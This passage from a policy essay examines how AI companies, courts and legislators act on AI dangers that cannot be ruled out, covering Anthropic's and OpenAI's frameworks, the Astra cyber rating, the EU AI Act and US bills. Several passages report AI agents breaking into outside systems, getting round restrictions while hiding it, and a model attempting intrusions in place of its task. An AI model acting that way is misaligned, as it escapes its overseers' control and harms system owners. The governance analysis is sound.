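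The Delphi would also need safeguards against its usual errors. The organizers could fix the number of rounds at two and count votes against the original membership, so that a threshold of ten of twelve still requires ten votes if three people leave. Before the first round, they could privately record who thinks the hypothesis is false, then report how many of those skeptics voted that it can't be dismissed. This would show whether the agreement includes skeptics while preserving anonymity. Choosing the twelve members fairly is a separate problem, because whoever picks the panel can influence the vote.

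Nobody has yet tested such a panel on AI, and anonymous votes may persuade a reluctant government less than a text its own delegates approved. Publishing the votes and reasons from both rounds would help. If five skeptics said in September that the danger could be dismissed and four of them reversed their votes in October, a government should want to know which argument changed their minds. If none of the four can name one, they probably just conformed to the group, and the trigger should not go off.

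## How AI companies act on risks they cannot rule out

Even the quickest of these panels would need weeks, and a company with a finished model usually wants to decide sooner. Several leading AI companies already act on unconfirmed dangers without convening a panel. They use a rule-out standard, applying safeguards unless they can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Birch rejected such a standard for sentience. It works for AI models only as long as the companies' tests can still show that some models lack the capability.

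### From a threshold to safeguards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had since adopted similar ones.

A company first defines a threshold, a capability that would call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can't test this directly, because they would have to help someone build a weapon. They use proxy tasks instead and ask outside experts to find out how much dangerous help the model will give. Staff then judge whether the results put the model far enough below the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that the stronger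 safeguards apply both to a model that reaches a threshold and to one that the company has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. An unclear result therefore counts in favor of the stronger safeguards, which would not apply if the rule required proof of danger.

Anthropic at first relied on tests specified in advance, but in October 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the change made the standard harder to check from outside, because judging whether a case is strong enough requires access to the evidence, and seeing whether a model failed a named test does not.

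The standard also depends on how hard evaluators try to draw out a model's full abilities. If they try too little, the model looks weaker than it is and they may clear it by mistake. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its website (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

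### Two precautionary launches in 2025

Anthropic first used its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed them, but its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

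The tests still distinguished between models. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic evaluated at the same time, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. The test results were only part of the reason for the decision, because after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already planned to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not established a need, partly to practice before the protections became essential.

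The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that checked what users asked and what Claude answered. They blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and it allowed exemptions for vetted organizations. To protect the model's weights from theft, it required two people to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave its systems. The classifiers used what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. These drawbacks are small enough that even a low probability of a mass-casualty attack would justify accepting them.

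Anthropic kept the option to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. That option now matters much less, because version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, treats ASL-3 as a minimum that the company will maintain or improve.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and activated the safeguards for that level. It had no "definitive evidence" that the system met the threshold, which was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets these levels, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

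OpenAI's wording is even less informative than Anthropic's, because a company can lack definitive evidence whether its tests came close to showing a danger or showed almost nothing. An outsider cannot tell from either company's phrase whether the probability was 2 percent or 60 percent. Later research has not settled whether the two companies were right. A year afterward, the UN panel still described the extent of the biological risk as poorly understood.

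### A threshold that became harder to rule out

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a remote, entry-level researcher at Anthropic. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the most pressing risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them.

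When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for the next model, Opus 4.6. This was sensible, because Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold was doubtful. The report covered similar ground to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, so it mattered less whether the model had crossed it.

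Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. According to Williams and Freund, the new version replaced AI R&D-4 and a higher threshold with a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic also dropped its promise to produce the affirmative case about misalignment that reaching AI R&D-4 would have required.

The company has revised the new threshold twice since then. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. If effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth that year. AI tools that sped up research a great deal would not cross the threshold if other obstacles kept overall progress steady. A model that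 could do every junior researcher's job might therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The record does not show that Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 because it could no longer rule it out. The rewritten policy also added regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models. Still, anyone relying on the old rule would have lost it just as it was about to matter.

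### OpenAI's Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. As defined in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

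- without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever the company's plans for the model. OpenAI had also committed to pausing development at that point to work out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company suspended internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

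OpenAI described broader measures on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and it had not yet moved many tasks involving Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

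If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, which is too little time for an outside panel to do so. If staff can't rule out a breach in that time, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Expert-led tests had resolved the doubt by September 1. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore designated it Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on August 28. It now judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

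If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have kept developing a Critical model for 25 days under weaker controls. That is the best evidence so far for acting on a finding that a risk cannot be ruled out. But the finding was not the only cause of the pause. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and although Astra was not involved, OpenAI cited both the finding and the break-in as reasons to slow down. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. The finding alone might have led to a shorter pause, or none.

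Outside evaluators' findings differed. Irregular, which tests AI models for cyber risks, concluded that attackers could use the released model, GPT-6 Astra, to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Since the Critical definition depends on hardened targets, a skeptic could have cited this result against the rating.

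The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported stronger results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had gone through a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

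AISI took the results as support for rating both models Critical. The conditions favored the attacker, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results show what the models can do rather than what ordinary users can get from them. Testing without safeguards is the right way to assess a capability threshold, but this test came nearly four months after OpenAI had to decide.

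### Why Anthropic did not pause

That August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. It argued that those safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause. Both companies had recently had incidents. In Anthropic's case, models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet.

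Both positions could be reasonable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Anthropic may have had better evidence about its own models. An outsider can't easily tell, because each company judged its own models against its own rule. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to go public and had signed an industry statement on "pacing" development.

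Their rules also cover different dangers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a subject under assessment. Hacking ability like Astra's would therefore not by itself cross any threshold at Anthropic, though it could matter to an assessment of sabotage. The other company's rule can require a response to that ability.

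### The rules at the end of 2026

Anthropic now keeps two separate lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarizes both, as they appear in version 3.4 of its policy.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training in making known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
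| Ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; advise governments on early detection | The same argument, covering well-funded teams as well |
| Reliance on AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings | Publish the systems' abilities and behavior, how staff monitor them, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
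| Automation of research, especially AI research | Security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review of risk reports | A strong argument that covers states, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

The right-hand column is a demanding rule-out standard, because the developer must show that the danger is low. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. For models that cross the research threshold, it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

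OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and loosened it in April 2025. Before the change, it had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Afterward, it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

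The new approach puts more weight on training. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, and the company was still developing a framework to require it. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to staff use to public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. By then OpenAI had paused again, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

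Google DeepMind has set alert thresholds below the capability levels that would call for new safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company examines it more closely before anyone concludes that it is dangerous. This resembles the buffer that Karnofsky recommends, and it gives the company a response between clearing a model and restricting it.

### Who sets the bar and who can move it

The main advantage of these rules is speed. OpenAI restricted Astra within days of its first worrying results, using evidence that no outside panel had seen and without needing skeptics to agree or a government to pass a law. A company can also quickly adjust a safeguard that blocks too much legitimate work, which limits the harm from acting on a false alarm.

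The drawback is that the company controls nearly every part of the trigger rule. It writes the hypothesis, chooses the tests, decides how much doubt is too much and selects the measure. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must approve a decision to proceed only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are as risky. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have severe consequences for the company. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this problem as one reason for rewriting the policy.

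A company can also change the rule. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said a catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but an independent reviewer would have been better placed to judge. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust request outside review of risk reports.

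The most serious change was dropping the commitment to pause. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund think that removing this language makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Yet they came to prefer the rewrite to the alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use an escape clause that let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without similar safeguards. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. Their argument about Anthropic is persuasive, but it also implies that a voluntary rule is weakest when following it would put a company at a disadvantage to rivals that do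 not follow it.

Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for delays. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. These checks make it harder for a company to hide a bad judgment, but they do not let outsiders decide how much risk is acceptable.

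### When almost nothing can be ruled out

A rule-out standard works well while most models are clearly too weak to be dangerous. As models improve, more of them will succeed at every easy test of dangerous capabilities, including models that would be of little use to a real attacker. Even if the tests never clear a dangerous model, they will then also fail to clear some that pose little risk.

| | Early period | Later period |
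|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Safe models that the tests clear | 17 of 19 | 1 of 15 |
| Models the company cannot clear | 3 | 19 |
| Dangerous share of those models | 33% | 26% |
| Dangerous share of all models | 5% | 25% |

In the early period, failing to clear a model raises the chance that it is dangerous from 5 to 33 percent. In the later period, the chance rises only from 25 to 26 percent. The company still protects people from every dangerous model, but failing to clear a model no longer helps it decide which models need protection.

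If a safeguard causes little disruption, a company can apply it to every advanced model whether or not it can rule out the risk, as Anthropic now does with ASL-3. But a company whose rule made it pause for 19 models out of 20 would soon drop the rule. Disruptive measures like pauses therefore need harder tests, such as AISI's network, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two Astra models never failed. They may also need a higher bar than "not ruled out", such as positive evidence of the kind OpenAI had by September 1.

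Once a company can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy provides for this in the case of sabotage. When the risk is merely plausible, a developer can argue mainly that its systems are too limited to do serious damage. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the developer has to rely on monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the systems are not inclined to deceive people.

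OpenAI made this kind of argument for releasing Astra. In its tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, about one in twelve, although further safeguards might have caught them. OpenAI also reported that in another set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did.

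These results are encouraging but harder to interpret than a model's failure on a laboratory test. A model that lacks an ability will fail everywhere, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, especially if it can recognize the test. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

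## What regulators must show before they can act

OpenAI could restrict Astra because of a doubt, since it owned the model. A regulator needs legal authority to restrict another party's model, and the developer can ask a court whether the evidence was good enough. Courts faced that question long before AI, in disputes over animal feed, beef and an industrial solvent.

### Three rulings on uncertain dangers

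In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and that related medicines would then stop working in hospitals. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban in court and asked for it to be suspended until the case was decided. The court's president refused in 1999. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he found that the danger could not be ruled out and that the consequences would be very serious.

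In 2002, the court issued its full judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99) and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from UNEP, the UN's environment program. The legal commentary *Precautionary Principle* quotes the two limits the court set. Regulators do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be, but they may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" that rests on unverified conjecture. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the fear. The EU's own advisory committee had seen no immediate risk to public health, but the court let the Council depart from that opinion because the Council had given scientific reasons of comparable quality.

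The second dispute was over the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require governments to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. A first panel held that the assessment had to match mainstream science. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), ruling that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when lives are at risk.

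The Community still lost because, as *Dueling Risk Assessments* (2000) explains, it had neither followed international standards nor produced a sufficient risk assessment. Most of its studies dealt with hormones in general rather than residues in meat, and the one expert who quantified the risk from residues had not studied it himself. A minority of scientists can therefore be enough if they have examined the particular danger. The WTO's food rules do not apply to chatbots, but by analogy, a few respected researchers who had tested a model could support a restriction on it, while a general argument that intelligent machines seek power probably could not.

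American law has been stricter. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one (*Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, 2011). Nobody disputed that benzene causes cancer, but OSHA had not shown how much harm benzene did at the old limit. It assumed that no level was safe and set the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly reach. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). A plurality of the justices held that OSHA must first find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2020). Justice Powell would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits (Environmental Law Reporter, *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO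 v. American Petroleum Inst.*).

The plurality required OSHA to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". The justices' example of a risk that a reasonable person might call significant was a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing benzene. OSHA had to be more than 50 percent sure that the risk was at least about that large, but it did not have to show a 50 percent chance of harm. It could also use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

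Read this way, the Benzene test is less of an obstacle to early action on AI than its reputation suggests. If a risk of one in a thousand counts as significant, all ten of the experts who disagreed about an agent that resists shutdown gave estimates that qualify, since the lowest was 3 percent. A regulator would find it harder to justify the 3 percent to a judge. Deaths among benzene workers can be counted, but Narayanan and Kapoor would argue that the AI figure is based on very little. OSHA did not readopt its limit of one part per million, this time with a quantitative estimate of the risk, until 1987, nine years after first adopting it, and AI could change a great deal during a delay that long.

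A later dispute under the Benzene test comes closest to showing how much legal weight agreement on possibility carries. Workers in cottonseed oil mills breathe a dust similar to the one that causes lung disease in textile mills. According to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity and unanimously recommended medical checks on workers, partly to collect evidence about the true risk. The government nevertheless found in 1985 that there was "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that lower exposure limits could reduce. It exempted the mills from the limits but required the medical checks, which a federal appeals court upheld. Unanimous concern was therefore enough to support monitoring but not a restriction, much the same division that Casper and colleagues draw between process rules and substantive ones.

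### The EU's ladder of evidence

Of the laws in force, the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a graded trigger rule for advanced AI. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm in the EU through actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can contest this, but it has to make the case that its model is an exception.

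Four articles then take the authorities from a suspicion to a recall:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of independent experts may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk group. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons.
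2. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission may demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying with the Act. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office may test a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or in order to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code.
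4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission may request safeguards if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The authorities can sometimes use the later powers without an alert, and an alert does not oblige them to act. A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled the power to impose these fines to begin on August 2, 2026.

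Agreement that a risk is possible would matter most at the first step. A skeptic can accept the standard of "reason to suspect", since people often suspect things they think are probably false. Like Birch's clause (b), the requirement of a concrete and identifiable risk excludes dangers that nobody can describe. By the fourth step the panel's agreement is no longer enough, because the concern must come from an evaluation. A developer can therefore contest a safeguard by challenging the tests, but if its model performs badly in them, it will find it hard to argue that the concern is hypothetical.

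Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards, the milder measure, but sets no separate standard of evidence for a recall. It would be strange if the Commission needed less evidence to remove a model from the market than to require a filter on it. A court would probably apply something like the test in *Pfizer* to recalls, along with the general EU principle that a measure must be proportionate.

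The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, handles uncertainty differently. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For most dangers, a developer that signs must work out whether its model could give rise to them and whether they fit the definition of systemic risk. But it must always treat four listed dangers as systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters have in effect already judged these possible, so nobody has to prove it again for each model.

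The developer must also set acceptable risk levels in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. These requirements resemble the company frameworks, except that the AI Office can ask to see the developer's reasoning.

### What the states can do

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

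None of them authorizes an order to stop a model on the grounds that a catastrophe is plausible. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines what developers must assess and disclose. The state can fine a company for failing to publish a framework, breaking its own framework, hiding an incident or making false statements. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it would break no rule, even if every expert agreed that its model may be dangerous.

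SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in its first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but amendments negotiated by the governor removed it. "Unreasonable risk" can cover a danger that is unlikely but very large, so agreement that a harm is possible could have mattered in court. Opponents fairly complained that a developer could not know in advance what a judge would find unreasonable.

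Even the duty to report depends largely on harm that has already happened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026. It notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover models that use deception to evade their developer's controls. That is a narrow exception to the harm requirement for laws meant to give early warning. OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions in the summer of 2026 without killing or injuring anyone. Whether a state law requires such an episode to be reported may depend on whether the agents' attempts to hide what they were doing count as the kind of deception the law covers.

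### Federal bills and the word "imminent"

The federal government has moved quickly from encouraging voluntary cooperation to discussing licenses. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). An earlier draft had said 90 days, and the final order expressly rejected mandatory licensing (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). Six months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. They also reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

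Congress had enacted none of its own proposals by December 5. The most fully worked-out test is in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the same scale as in California's law, through a model's help with weapons, its unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or its escape from control.

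This definition requires the risk to be present or impending, but it does not say the disaster must be. Suppose a model on sale has a 2 percent chance of helping someone cause a pandemic within five years. The disaster is neither certain nor near, but the risk arguably exists today, and if 2 percent is "material", the Secretary could act. A developer's lawyers would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, since almost every material risk from a model in use is present, and a judge might well agree. Whether a finding of possibility could support an order under this bill depends on which reading prevails, and adding a sentence to the bill would settle the question.

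The procedure lets the Secretary issue a short order on less evidence than a longer one requires. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding. Because of this requirement, expert agreement on which tests count would shape what the Secretary has to show.

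The July bill also has a second, different standard. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private assessor, to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This would write nearly the break-even calculation into law, and it depends just as much on a usable probability. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The bill's incident rules are also broader than the states'. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt, and the 72-hour reporting period would start once they had facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

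Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of three serious proposals, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and unlike the July text, none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require approval before anyone could release an advanced model, so a developer with an inconclusive safety case would have to wait. This would reverse the usual burden of proof. Under an emergency power, a model whose safety is uncertain stays on the market until the government has made its case. Under the Act, a regulator might decline to approve a model without proving that it was dangerous, although the courts would presumably expect reasons.

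The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, combines the two approaches. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before release or internal use, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An emergency power would cover models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", as one sponsor puts it in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the only standard in force would be the emergency one, which is the hardest to meet when a danger is merely possible. Over those 18 months, at the rate Bengio and colleagues found, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow about sixfold.

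Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A government with only the evidence that led Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4 would almost certainly lose under this standard. A defender of the bill could answer that blocking a model is a much heavier measure than adding filters to one, and that officials may abuse a power that needs no judge, for example to punish a company that has criticized them. These are good reasons to require a quick court hearing, but weaker reasons to require imminent danger, because a judge can review a lower standard too.

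Two other proposals use different standards. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle them or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of systems deemed capable of causing catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Capability is much easier to establish than imminence because evaluators can test for it, but many useful systems could meet that standard. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

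### Where an agreed possibility would count

The table sets out the laws and the main proposals. The entries for the FRONTIER Act follow the July text.

| Law or proposal | Power | Evidence required | Who decides | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Alert to the AI Office | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | Scientific panel | The panel, in a reasoned alert |
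| EU AI Act, Articles 91–92 | Information requests and testing | A need to check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Commission and AI Office | The authorities give grounds; the developer must cooperate |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Safeguards, restriction or recall | Serious and substantiated concern for safeguards; "necessary and appropriate" for a recall | Commission | Commission |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Fines, but no order to halt a model for plausible risk | Proof that the developer broke a duty | State officials and courts | State |
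| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Secretary, if the developer asks for a hearing |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same for 90 days, renewable | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons | Commerce Secretary | Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Refusal of approval for release | Failure to satisfy the regulator | Regulator in the Commerce Department | In effect, the developer |
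| SAFE AI Act draft | Blocking a release; emergency halt | Unacceptable danger; for a halt, serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Developer to meet the standards; government to justify a halt |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Blocking a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Court | Government |

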